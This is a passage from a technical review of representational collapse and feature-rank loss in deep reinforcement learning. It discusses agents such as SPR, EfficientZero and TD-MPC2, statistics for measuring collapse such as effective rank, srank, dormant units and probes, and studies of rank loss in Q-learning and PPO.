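| Rainbow without latent prediction | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| No projection or prediction heads | 0.437 | 0.171 |
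| SPR with an added uniformity penalty | 0.422 | 0.176 |
| Squared distance instead of cosine similarity | 0.047 | 0.040 |

The researchers caution that a handful of games can determine the median.

Several of these comparisons measure performance and provide no evidence about collapse. Predicting further ahead helped up to about five steps, so much of SPR's benefit came from modelling how the game changes. Augmentation also helped, but its effect was largely independent of latent prediction. SPR raised Rainbow's mean score by about 0.22 both with augmentation (from 0.480 to 0.704) and without it (from 0.240 to 0.463). The version without heads may have done worse because its prediction loss trained only the convolutional encoder, which has about 80,000 of the network's three to four million parameters.

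Removing the stop-gradient is a more direct test. Schwarzer and colleagues attributed the lower scores to representational collapse, but they did not measure the latents. Complete collapse is unlikely, because an agent with constant latents could not respond to the game and should score close to zero. Without augmentation, the version with no stop-gradient had a mean of 0.375 and a median of 0.208, both at least as high as Rainbow's 0.240 and 0.204. The encoder may have lost some dimensions or facts, but we cannot tell which from the scores.

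The version with squared distance scored close to zero, as expected if it had collapsed completely. The researchers concluded that it had collapsed and pointed to the similar failure of DeepMDP. Another explanation is that the squared loss overwhelmed the Q-learning loss, because it has no upper limit, while the cosine loss stays between −5 and 5 over five steps. Measuring the variance of the latents would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

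The slow target encoder mattered little. Schwarzer and colleagues tried nine values of τ between 0 and 0.999 on ten games, and SPR never failed to train. With augmentation, τ = 0 worked best. BYOL, the image-learning method from which SPR takes much of its design, learns very poor representations at that setting. The researchers suggested that the Q-learning gradient protects SPR from collapse, but they did not test SPR without it. In 2022, Tang and colleagues analysed mathematically how a stop-gradient can prevent collapse in self-predictive reinforcement learning without relying on reward.

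The uniformity penalty directly opposes collapse by spreading the latents over the surface of a sphere, but adding it reduced SPR's mean score from 0.704 to 0.422. This is a further hint that collapse was not limiting SPR, because the penalty should otherwise have helped, unless it did more harm in other ways. The experiment used only one setting of the penalty, so a weaker one might have worked better.

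### EfficientZero, BBF and TD-MPC2

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) added a similar loss to MuZero, an agent that plans by searching through predicted latents. MuZero trains its latents only to predict rewards, values and the policy. The new agent, EfficientZero, also trains the latents it predicts over five steps to match the encodings of the observations that followed. It uses a stop-gradient on the target, as SPR does, but no moving average. Its median score on Atari 100k was 1.090, making it the first agent to exceed human performance on the benchmark. Without the latent loss, its median score fell from 1.090 to 0.340 and its mean from 1.943 to 0.881.

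Ye and colleagues then froze the trained networks and trained decoders to reconstruct images from the latents. Latents encoded from current observations gave good reconstructions with or without the latent loss, but latents predicted by the transition model gave recognisable images only with it. The encoder therefore had not collapsed without the loss, but the transition model's latents no longer matched the encoder's. The large drop in score shows how useful latent prediction is for planning, not that the loss prevents collapse. EfficientZero's protection against collapse comes from the stop-gradient and from MuZero's original losses.

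*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) kept the SPR loss in BBF, a much larger agent that exceeded human performance on Atari 100k without planning. Removing the loss substantially reduced BBF's scores, but the loss was not the main source of the agent's improvement. Murphy ranks it sixth among ten components, behind changes such as a larger network and more frequent updates.

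BBF also periodically resets its final layers and moves the weights of its convolutional encoder halfway towards random values. This could in principle help an encoder recover from collapse, but the researchers introduced it to counter overfitting and did not test its effect on the latents. They also found that moving-average target networks became critical for large networks. Since the target networks also affect value learning and action selection, this result does not show that the latent targets need them. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still credits the SPR loss with richer representations early in training.

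*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) used latent prediction in a world model for planning in continuous control. At each predicted step, training minimises the squared distance between the predicted latent and the encoded next observation, with a stop-gradient on that target, along with the errors in predicted reward and value. The model predicts rewards and values from its own predicted latents, so the reward and value losses penalise discarding relevant information throughout the prediction. One set of hyperparameters worked across 104 tasks.

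TD-MPC2 also normalises its latents with a layer called SimNorm, which divides each latent into groups and applies a softmax to each group, so the numbers in a group are positive and sum to 1. Hansen and colleagues introduced it to prevent exploding gradients and describe it as essential for stable training. It also prevents the latents from shrinking to zero, because the squared length of a group of eight numbers is at least 1/8, the value when all eight are equal. However, SimNorm does not rule out a constant encoder, which gives every observation the same latent.

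*MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems do machine learning research, includes a task to design a better normalisation layer for TD-MPC2. It compares new designs with SimNorm, two other normalisation methods and no normalisation. It scores them by reward on three simulated control tasks, so a layer could score well even if its latents lost information that those tasks do not need.

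## How collapse is measured in trained agents

Several questions about the early agents remain open because researchers recorded game scores but did not examine the latents. Examining them requires a trained encoder, a batch of stored observations and a statistic. The usual statistics detect different kinds of collapse, and some papers use the same name for different calculations.

### Why a falling prediction loss is weak evidence

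In the two-state example, the loss fell because the latents shrank. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* (2026) describes another cause of falling loss. Early in training, an EMA target encoder stays so close to the main encoder that prediction becomes trivial, so the loss drops quickly while the latents remain useless for other tasks. This phase lasts thousands of steps on both images and sensor data, and ends when the encoder's updates outpace the EMA's smoothing.

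Dividing the loss by the latents' variance removes the effect of scale, but a predictor can still score well by copying the current latent if little changes between steps. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) therefore divides the prediction error after ten steps by the distance the true latent moves in one step. Copying scores about 10. A failed model of a pushing task scored 12.4, so its predictions were no better than copying.

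Even among models that work, the one with the most accurate predictions may not be the best planner. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) discusses three LeWorldModel checkpoints on TwoRoom. Checkpoints with more accurate one-step predictions planned better over short distances, but the least accurate checkpoint planned best over long distances.

### Variance and cosine similarity

For N latents with d dimensions, the variance of dimension j is

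Varⱼ = Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ − z̄ⱼ)² / (N − 1)

where z̄ⱼ is the mean of that dimension over the batch. This takes about N × d operations, so it is cheap enough to record at every training step. Under complete collapse, all the variances are close to zero. Dimensional collapse can leave them unchanged, because 50 dimensions that all contain a copy of x have a healthy variance each but use only one direction.

Pairwise cosine similarity compares the directions of two latents:

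cos(zᵢ, zₖ) = zᵢ · zₖ / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zₖ‖)

An average cosine similarity near 1 between pairs of latents suggests complete collapse. Computing the similarity of every pair takes about N² × d operations for N latents of dimension d. The average over all pairs, including each latent with itself, equals the squared length of the mean of the normalised latents, which takes only about N × d operations to compute.

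Average cosine similarity can mislead in both directions. If x is +1 or −1 and the latent is (10, x), every pair has a similarity of at least 0.98, even though the latent identifies x exactly. If the latent is (x, 0), half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have −1, so the average is zero, as it would be for latents spread evenly in every direction, although they all lie on one line.

### Rank measures

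Rank measures count the directions that the latents use. They are computed from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of a matrix Z with one latent per row. These values measure how far the latents extend along a set of perpendicular directions, so an unused direction has a singular value of zero. In trained networks, few singular values are exactly zero, so each measure needs a rule for handling small ones.

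Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, treats the singular values as shares of a total and takes the exponential of their entropy:

erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. *RankMe* (2022) applies essentially this formula to the embeddings of pretrained image encoders. The resulting score requires no labels or further training, and it predicted how well the encoders would do on other datasets.

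Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the srank of a value network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. Srank is the smallest k for which the k largest singular values of the feature matrix make up at least 99% of the sum of all its singular values.

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, instead counted the singular values of Z/√N that exceed a fixed threshold ε. Dividing by √N keeps the count from growing with the number of samples.

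Suppose the latents have mean zero and their singular values, divided by √N, are 5, 5, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum is 10.2. The first two values make up 98.04% of it and the first three 99.02%, so srank is 3. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with every latent divided by 1,000.

| Measure | Result | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| srank, 1% tolerance | 3 | 3 |
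| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | 2 | 2 |
| Singular values above ε = 0.01 | 4 | 0 |
| Nonzero singular values | 4 | 4 |

The third row uses squared singular values, which gives directions with small singular values much less weight. The fourth row depends on the threshold ε, and its first result would be 2 with ε = 0.5.

Ranks from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, which is easy to miss because papers use the same names for different measures. Kumar and colleagues also call srank "effective rank". Lyle and colleagues use "feature rank" for the thresholded count, while *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) uses it for the number of directions needed for 99% of the variance. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) use "feature rank" for the entropy-based effective rank of a policy network's features.

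The thresholded count is the only measure in the table that detects uniform shrinking, which is why Lyle and colleagues chose it. They showed that all features tend to zero in an idealised model of value learning without rewards. The count then falls to 0, while srank tends to 1 under further assumptions. A nonzero constant latent also has a rank of 1 unless one subtracts the mean first.

Computing the singular values takes on the order of N × d² operations when N is at least d. Tommaselli and colleagues computed them every 100 training iterations with 4,096 observations.

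Rank measures how many directions the latents use, which can exceed the number of facts they encode. For example, a latent (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) uses four directions to represent a single angle. Rank also does not show which facts are encoded, so a latent space can have nearly full rank and still omit hazards.

### Dormant neurons

Another approach counts units that have stopped responding. A common score for unit i divides its average absolute output by the mean of that average over all H units in the layer:

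sᵢ = E|hᵢ| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ|)

A unit is dormant if its score is below a small threshold, such as 0.025. Counting dormant units takes as little compute as measuring variance and doesn't require singular values. The count is most useful for ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and can get stuck there.

The fraction of dormant units is a poor measure of whether the active units carry different information. If every unit outputs 1 for every observation, all dormancy scores are 1 and no unit counts as dormant, even though the representation has collapsed completely. A layer with many dormant units may also still encode everything the task needs in its active units.

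### Probes

Variance, rank and dormancy require no knowledge of the environment's true state. Probes, such as the one that located the red cube from PBL's agent state, do require it, because researchers train them on a variable's true values. A linear probe predicts the variable as ŝ = Wz + b, while a nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. One common score on held-out data is

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

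A probe's R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. When a paper reports only raw errors, comparing them with the error from guessing the mean helps show how much the probe recovered. In the failed pushing model from *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, a nonlinear probe located the pusher with an error of 163 pixels, while guessing its mean position would have given an error of about 165.

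Using both linear and nonlinear probes helps distinguish lost information from information that is present but hard to read linearly. Maes and colleagues found that in LeWorldModel's PushT latents, the block's true angle had a correlation of 0.902 with a linear probe's predictions and 0.990 with a nonlinear probe's. For the robot gripper's rotation about the vertical axis in Cube, the correlations were only 0.124 and 0.213. The images show this rotation, since probes on the frozen encoder of another world model, DINO-WM, reached 0.828 and 0.917. LeWorldModel's encoder apparently lost most of this information while keeping the gripper's position almost perfectly.

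Probes take more work than the other measures because they need labelled states, usually from a simulator, and a separate training run for each variable. They also test only the variables researchers think to include. A powerful probe may recover a variable that has little effect on the distances a planner uses.

### Problems specific to reinforcement learning

An agent's policy affects which observations it collects. If a robot learns to stand still, its recent latents may use fewer directions even though the encoder has not changed. Lyle and colleagues define feature rank for a fixed distribution of states, whereas Kumar and colleagues sample from the agent's replay buffer during online training. A fixed set of observations makes checkpoints comparable but becomes less typical of what the agent sees as training proceeds. Measuring rank on both sets would help separate changes in the encoder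 from changes in the data.

Averaging over different situations can also hide differences between networks. Tommaselli and colleagues compared two network designs for controlling the four-legged robot Spot. They measured the effective rank of the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each action responds to each observation variable. Averaged over all states, the ranks were similar, at 9.77 and 9.85. But one design's rank was 1.36 higher when at most one foot was on the ground than when three or four were, while the other design's rank differed by only 0.11. This contrast shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they used the raw units of the observations, so these ranks also depend on scaling.

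Batch size also limits the measured rank, because N latents cannot have a rank above N. Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel, which has 192-dimensional latents, in batches of 128 sequences, so the latents from one time step of a batch can span at most 128 dimensions. Even having as many samples as dimensions is not enough for an accurate estimate. A 192-dimensional isotropic Gaussian varies equally in every direction, but 192 samples from it have an effective rank of only about 155. Lyle and colleagues used 5,000 samples.

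Normalization layers can hide a shrinking latent. Layer normalization rescales each latent using its own mean and spread, so the output barely changes when the input shrinks. Batch normalization rescales each dimension to a variance of about 1 over the batch. With the usual constant of 0.00001 added to the variance, a dimension with a standard deviation of only 0.01 before the layer has one of 0.95 after it. Variance is therefore more informative when measured before such a layer.

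However, normalization does not ensure a high rank. *R2R2* (2026) added a loss against redundant features to SimbaV2, a heavily normalized network, and trained it on a simulated running humanoid with 20 updates per environment step. The added loss made the effective rank higher and more stable.

Finally, a low rank may suit a simple task. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* includes a pendulum that is described by its angle and velocity until it falls. On the pendulum, an encoder with an EMA target had an effective rank of only 1.6 out of 32, but its planner still reached 82% of goals three steps away. Encoders trained with VICReg or LeWorldModel's losses had ranks of 25 to 32 across four environments and reached all of these pendulum goals. The paper's own method had ranks of 6 to 18 and planned best for distant goals. The highest rank therefore did not give the best planner, although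 an extremely low rank did hurt planning.

### Does rank predict return?

Kumar and colleagues found that low srank generally accompanied poor returns in Atari games and simulated control. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues tested this association more widely in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022). Their agents learned from fixed datasets, so changes in the policy could not alter the training data.

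On Atari, higher srank correlated with higher returns when the comparison covered only one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. When the researchers added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed ranks performed as well as the best in the first comparison, and some with high ranks performed poorly.

One experiment trained 256 configurations for two million steps on the games Asterix and Gravitar, varying factors such as the activation function, learning rate and amount of data. Effective rank (srank) correlated strongly with return in networks with ReLU units but not in those with tanh units. On Gravitar, ReLU networks with above-median srank scored 1.146 higher on a normalised scale than those below the median, compared with a gap of 0.185 for tanh networks. Switching from ReLU to tanh also raised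 srank by about 67, so srank is a poor guide to return when a comparison mixes the two activations.

Comparing high-rank and low-rank networks does not show that rank causes the difference in their returns, because another factor may affect both rank and returns. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the low rank and poor returns late in some training runs to large numbers of dead ReLU units. A sharp fall in rank can still be a useful warning of poor returns for ReLU networks trained in similar ways.

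Lyle and colleagues studied Rainbow agents, which collect their own data, on Atari games where Rainbow did not exceed human performance. Agents with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, while those with high rank tended to score more. The researchers concluded that a sufficiently high rank appears necessary for learning but does not guarantee it.

Later evidence is also mixed. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a standard Q-learning agent with a new method, SCORER, on a simplified version of Breakout. The standard agent's srank started at about 107 out of 128 and took 40 million steps to reach about 119, whereas SCORER's was high almost from the start. SCORER's largest lead in return came in the same period, but the paper notes that this does not establish causation.

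Tommaselli and colleagues found that feature rank can rise without any benefit. They doubled the number of passes over each batch of experience when training Spot's policies, which is known to destabilise this kind of training. Feature rank rose by roughly 25% in one network design, but the reward for a correct gait did not improve.

### Does probe accuracy predict planning success?

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2026) compared LeWorldModel on PushT with three variants that had extra losses, such as one for predicting actions. None of the models collapsed, and their linear-probe R² scores for the state and actions differed by at most 0.03, but planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. Each model was trained only once, for one epoch. After ten epochs, the best variant led the published LeWorldModel result by only 2.7 percentage points, so part of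 the original gap reflects how quickly the models learned.

To test the planner's distances, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random action sequences for each of 30 start-goal pairs. They ranked them by predicted latent distance to the goal and by true distance in the simulator. The average rank correlation was 0.280 for LeWorldModel and 0.031 for a version that collapsed without its penalty. But two variants with nearly equal correlations, 0.420 and 0.412, succeeded in 64.0% and 92.7% of episodes. The correlation separated the collapsed model from the others but did not rank the best planners correctly.

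The same comparison with random actions helps explain why some collapsed models still succeed. Random actions solved 48% of Cube episodes, matching the success rate Min and colleagues reported for their collapsed model. In TwoRoom, random actions never succeeded, but Wang and colleagues' collapsed model reached 41.3% of goals. Its latents must have retained some useful differences, although the correlation on random plans was only 0.012.

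*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* reports a similar limit for a measure of action sensitivity, which compares the spread of predictions under different actions with the latent's true motion. Every model that scored below about 0.05 failed, but models that scored higher had success rates ranging from 1% to 83%.

Agents with similar returns can differ in ways that probes reveal. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) used a simulated jet engine in which dirt hides slow, underlying wear. An agent trained on reward tracked the dirt, which its maintenance actions could remove, but discarded the wear. Training the encoder first as a JEPA, then freezing it and learning a policy from reward, made the wear easier to recover. The second agent's reward matched the first's, so comparing rewards alone would not have shown that the first agent had lost information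 about wear.

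## Loss of feature rank in value learning, from 2020

The Q-learning agents in the srank studies had no latent-prediction loss, yet their features lost rank during training. Value learning also trains a network towards its own output for a later state, and the reward in the target prevents only some kinds of collapse. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several explanations for the loss of rank and disagreed about how much harm it does.

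### Value learning as self-prediction

A value network usually ends in a linear layer. Its features φ(s) are the outputs of the last hidden layer, and its value estimate is V(s) = φ(s)·w. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains both φ and w on the loss

L = E[(φ(s)·w − sg(r + γφ(s′)·w))²]

where sg marks a stop-gradient. Tang and colleagues describe this as self-prediction specialised to values. In most deep agents, a target network computes the next state's value in the target.

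The reward normally rules out a constant value function, but it constrains the features much less. If one feature equals the true value and all the others are zero, the expected TD error is zero in every state, although the features have a rank of 1. The low rank is a problem only because the value function changes whenever the policy improves. Two states with equal values under the old policy may have different values under the new one, and if they share the same features, no change to w can make their predicted values differ.

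### Repeated regression onto bootstrapped targets

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues named this loss of rank "implicit under-parameterization", because a large network behaves like a small one even though no term in the loss function explicitly encourages this. They trained Q-networks on fixed datasets from Atari games, simulated control tasks and small grid worlds. After an initial period, srank fell in all three settings. On Atari, only 20 to 100 of the 512 feature directions remained in use, and a dataset four times as large did not prevent the fall. When agents collected their own data, more gradient updates per environment step made the rank fall sooner and lowered returns.

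Three further experiments tested possible causes. Rank still fell when the researchers reset the network to random weights before each round of regression, so damage carried over in the weights could not fully explain the loss. It also fell when the network only evaluated a fixed policy. It did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns, which are computed from observed rewards. The researchers concluded that bootstrapping was central to the problem.

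Their first theoretical model treats learning as a series of regressions. Let R be the vector of expected rewards and P the transition matrix, which contains the probabilities of moving between state-action pairs under the policy. A matrix A represents the fact that a limited amount of gradient descent fits some directions better than others. Each round gives Qₖ₊₁ = A(R + γPQₖ), so starting from zero,

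Qₖ = A(I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹)R, where S = γPA

Suppose S multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.1. After one round, the sum in brackets multiplies both by 1. After ten rounds, it multiplies the first by 6.51 and the second by 1.11, and with more rounds these factors approach 10 and 1.11. Srank falls as the factors become less equal.

However, this also happens when every regression is exact. A is then the identity, and the sum converges to (I − γP)⁻¹, the correct map from rewards to values. The model therefore gives no way to distinguish harmful rank loss from the unequal singular values that a correct value function requires. A second model, of a deep linear network, addresses the features more directly. Large singular values grow faster than small ones within each round of regression, and bootstrapping compounds the effect over many rounds.

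Kumar and colleagues then added a penalty on σ²_max − σ²_min, the difference between the largest and smallest squared singular values of the features. With 5% of the recorded Atari data, the penalty improved DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, on all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an offline method that penalises erroneous Q-values, on 11 games, with a median gain of 14.1%. For agents that collected their own data, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%.

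### Changing targets and sparse rewards

Lyle and colleagues studied capacity loss, a network's declining ability to fit new targets within a fixed number of updates. In one experiment without reinforcement learning, they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to match the outputs of a random network, which they replaced 30 times. Small networks got worse at fitting each new set of targets, while networks with about a million parameters got better. A sequence of unrelated targets can therefore reduce capacity without any bootstrapping, at least in networks that are small for the task.

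They also took checkpoints of three kinds of Atari agent and trained each one to match the outputs of random networks. In most of the games tested, later checkpoints were on average modestly worse at this. Feature rank depended more on reward. In the games they examined closely, it fell consistently only in those with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. However, Rainbow's feature rank declined in most of the full set of 57 Atari games after the first 10 million frames.

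Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, had already derived a model that helps explain the role of sparse rewards. Many linear value heads with fixed random weights read the same features. If all rewards are zero and there are enough heads, the feature matrix Φ, with one row per state, follows

Φ(t) = exp(−t(I − γP))Φ(0)

The component of the features along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ decays at rate 1 − γλ. In the two-state example from the first section, the component that is the same in both states has λ = 1, and the component that distinguishes them has λ = 0.8. With γ = 0.99, their decay rates are 0.01 and 0.208. After 20 units of time, the shared component retains 82% of its size and the distinguishing one only 1.6%, so the two states become almost indistinguishable long before the features vanish.

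When rewards are not zero, the features in one version of the model converge to V(s) multiplied by a fixed random vector, so the value function is the only direction the reward preserves.

Real agents train their heads as well as their features. If a head's weights reach zero first, its gradient no longer changes the features, so the features may stop learning without vanishing. The fixed-head model is most relevant to agents with many heads, such as QR-DQN, which predicts many quantiles of the return and collapsed most severely in the sparse-reward experiments. Lyle and colleagues add that ReLU units are especially at risk, because features close to zero can get stuck there.

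Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), adds extra linear heads gᵢ to the network and penalises

Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − βgᵢ(x; θ₀))²

where θ₀ contains the network's initial weights. The experiments used ten heads and β = 100. Each target is a fixed random function of the observation, much like the random projections tested with PBL, so constant features cannot match it.

InFeR improved Rainbow's overall results on the 57 games, mostly where Rainbow had performed far below humans. Adding InFeR to a double DQN agent that had never earned any reward on Montezuma's Revenge let it overtake standard Rainbow, even though the agent still explored by occasionally choosing random actions. Adding the outputs of a separate random network to Rainbow's features gave no similar benefit, so InFeR appears to work by changing how the earlier layers learn rather than because the random features it preserves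 are useful themselves. InFeR slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids, but doubling the width of the feature layer reduced or removed the slowdown.

### Co-adaptation of successive features

Bootstrapping can also increase the similarity between the features of successive state-action pairs. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) call this feature co-adaptation and measure it with the dot product φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′). They trained value networks on 1% of the recorded data from two Atari games, using four kinds of target.

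| Method | Next action used in the target | Dot product during training |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo regression | none | low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | the action in the dataset | low and stable |
| TD learning | a new draw from the policy that produced the data | keeps rising |
| Q-learning | the action with the highest predicted value | keeps rising |

Offline SARSA also bootstraps, so bootstrapping alone does not explain the rise. Unlike offline SARSA, TD learning and Q-learning use next actions that may not appear in the dataset. If a state-action pair is missing from the dataset, the network's prediction for it is never trained directly, but is still used in the target for another pair.

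The DR3 analysis considers large networks that have many ways to fit the same data. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise in gradient descent, training favours solutions with a low value of

Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ∇Q(s, a)·∇Q(s′, a′)

For the last layer's weights, the gradient ∇Q is φ. The first term then favours short feature vectors, and the second favours large dot products between the feature vectors of successive state-action pairs. If every next pair also appears in the data as a current pair, the first term outweighs the second because γ is below 1. If a pair appears only in targets, the first term does not limit the length of its feature vector.

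A case with one feature shows why this can be harmful. Suppose φ is 1 for the current pair and 2 for the next, the reward is zero and γ is 0.99. The prediction is w and the target is 1.98w. If this is the only transition in the data, every update moves w further from zero, so the value diverges. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that TD learning with fixed features does not converge when the sum of the successive dot products is at least 1/γ times the sum of the squared feature lengths.

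Their DR3 penalty adds the dot products between the features of consecutive state-action pairs to the loss. On 17 Atari games with 5% of the data, it raised CQL's normalised score, averaged over training, from 78.1 to 105.7. Its median gain for CQL was 31.5%, about twice that of the earlier singular-value penalty. For REM, which uses an ensemble of Q-functions, the score rose from 25.9 to 60.2. DR3 also reduced rank collapse, although it contains no term for rank. Co-adaptation does not necessarily mean low rank, however, because dot products can be high when feature vectors are long as well as when they point in similar directions.

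### Dead units

ReLU networks can also lose rank when units die, meaning that they output zero for every input. A dead unit adds no direction, so a layer with D units, of which η are dead, has a rank of at most D − η. In the offline experiments of Gulcehre and colleagues, higher learning rates and smaller batches produced more dead units and lower srank. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions without bootstrapping, also lost rank at high learning rates, but TD losses caused severe rank loss at lower ones.

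The activation function mattered in the same way for agents with memory. On a navigation task in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment, recurrent networks with tanh units kept their rank, but the rank collapsed when ReLU replaced tanh.

Gulcehre and colleagues found that offline DQN with ReLU units could pass through three phases. Srank first fell sharply within a few updates, as the network learned simple behaviour. It then rose as the agent learned behaviour that earned high returns. In some long runs, srank later fell again, often to 1, and returns fell with it. A low srank alone therefore does not show whether an agent is beginning to learn or failing, although few units were dead during the first fall and many were during the last.

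### Rank loss in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a value network, the critic. It makes several passes, called epochs, over each batch of experience. To keep the new policy close to the old one, PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one rises above 1 + ε or falls below 1 − ε.

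Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting. They tested both tanh and ReLU networks on the control tasks. The actor's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of control task and activation. Performance collapsed in three games and three control tasks. Training for more epochs per batch made the collapse happen earlier.

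In the Atari game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed. An actor does not regress onto its own value predictions, so the explanation Kumar and colleagues gave for Q-learning does not apply to the actor's rank loss. Moalla and colleagues attribute it to changing data and objectives, which do more harm with extra epochs. After the collapse, most of the actor's units were dead and it chose actions with nearly the same probabilities in every state.

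Clipping fails to prevent this because it limits the update from each state separately, while states with aligned features change together. Suppose only one feature remains, with value 1 in state x and 2 in state y. Two actions start with probability 0.5 each, and training favours the first in both states. With ε = 0.2, clipping is meant to stop the first action's probability at 0.6 in each state. Updates from y stop when its probability reaches 0.6, but updates from x continue until the probability in x also reaches 0.6. By then, the shared weights have raised the probability in y to 0.69.

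Moalla and colleagues proposed Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which penalizes changes in the inputs to the actor's feature units during each round of training. PFO raised feature rank, reduced the number of dead units and prevented the performance collapse in two Atari games.

They also tested how sparse rewards affect an actor and critic that share all but their output layers. Sharing helped in Phoenix, where rewards are frequent, but caused rank to collapse completely in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. When they hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. This is stronger evidence for the role of sparse rewards than a comparison between games, because the game stayed the same.

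### Does low rank cause poor returns?

Extreme loss of feature rank must harm performance, because an actor whose features are zero in every state cannot respond to what it observes. On Atari, Moalla and colleagues place the danger at single-digit ranks, and Gulcehre and colleagues also found poor returns only when rank was severely low. Researchers disagree about whether less extreme losses matter.

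The best evidence that rank loss harms performance comes from interventions. The singular-value penalty, InFeR and PFO all tended to raise rank and often improved returns. In one run on a version of Pong with sparser rewards, Lyle and colleagues saw the agent learn the game only after its features had recovered from collapse. However, each intervention changes more than rank. For example, penalising the largest singular value also limits the scale of the features. Kumar and colleagues also wrote that their penalty addressed only a symptom.

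Gulcehre and colleagues found several cases in which rank and returns did not rise or fall together. A heavily weighted contrastive loss prevented rank collapse on Atari but lowered returns. Offline DQN had a much lower rank than behaviour cloning, yet it achieved higher returns and was more robust to shifted images. They also froze a partly trained agent and kept training a copy of it on the data the frozen agent produced. The copy's returns collapsed with Q-learning while its rank stayed level, and they fell with Monte Carlo targets even though its rank rose.

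Work from 2026 treats low rank as one of several signs of plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to adapt to new data or targets. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups low effective rank with dormant neurons and describes diverging Q-values as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports that soft actor-critic agents with many updates per environment step can recover from rank collapse but not from growing Q-values.

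*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) focuses instead on the rank of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how an update on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel depends on every layer, so a deficiency in its rank may not show up in the rank of the last layer's features. The paper proposes Sample Weight Decay as a remedy.

### What value and latent bootstrapping share

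For a fixed policy and a linear latent predictor B, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Value learning | Latent self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | φ(s)·w | φ(s)B |
| Target, with a stop-gradient | r + γφ(s′)·w | φ(s′) |
| Role of the learned map | w appears in the prediction and the target | B appears only in the prediction |
| Grounded quantity | reward | none |
| Constant features | cannot fit rewards that differ between states | can give zero loss |

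The stop-gradient makes both updates semi-gradients, and either can take its target from a target network. Averaging over next states turns φ(s′) into PΦ, so the learned features depend on the transition matrix P in both cases.

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the features that TD learning finds when it predicts a separate artificial reward for each state. They assumed that all states are equally frequent, that the last layer always fits as well as possible, and that the transition matrix P has real eigenvectors that span the state space. Under these assumptions, only features that span the eigenvectors of P with the largest eigenvalues can be stable. Tang and colleagues link latent self-prediction to the eigenvectors of P under related assumptions.

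Monte Carlo targets generally lead to different features, the leading singular vectors of (I − γP)⁻¹. The two sets of features agree when P is symmetric. Le Lan and colleagues confirmed these results in randomly generated 50-state environments. In their 2021 paper, Lyle and colleagues found a related difference in the value estimates. Monte Carlo learning shrinks the errors in all directions at the same rate, whereas TD learning removes errors along the leading eigenvectors of P last, so its estimates pick up information about transitions even without rewards.

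TD features do not always converge. Le Lan and colleagues showed that two-dimensional features keep rotating in a three-state cycle, because no suitable pair of real directions is stable. The rotation does not harm value learning in their example, since the last layer can adjust to it.

In this idealised setting, the features Φ also cannot lose rank. When the last layer W is optimal, ΦᵀE = 0, where E is the matrix of prediction errors weighted by how often each state occurs. Gradient descent changes Φ in the direction −EWᵀ, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant. Tang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for latent self-prediction. The rank loss in real value networks must therefore involve something absent from this setting, such as a last layer that isn't kept optimal as the features change, weights shared between states, or dead units.

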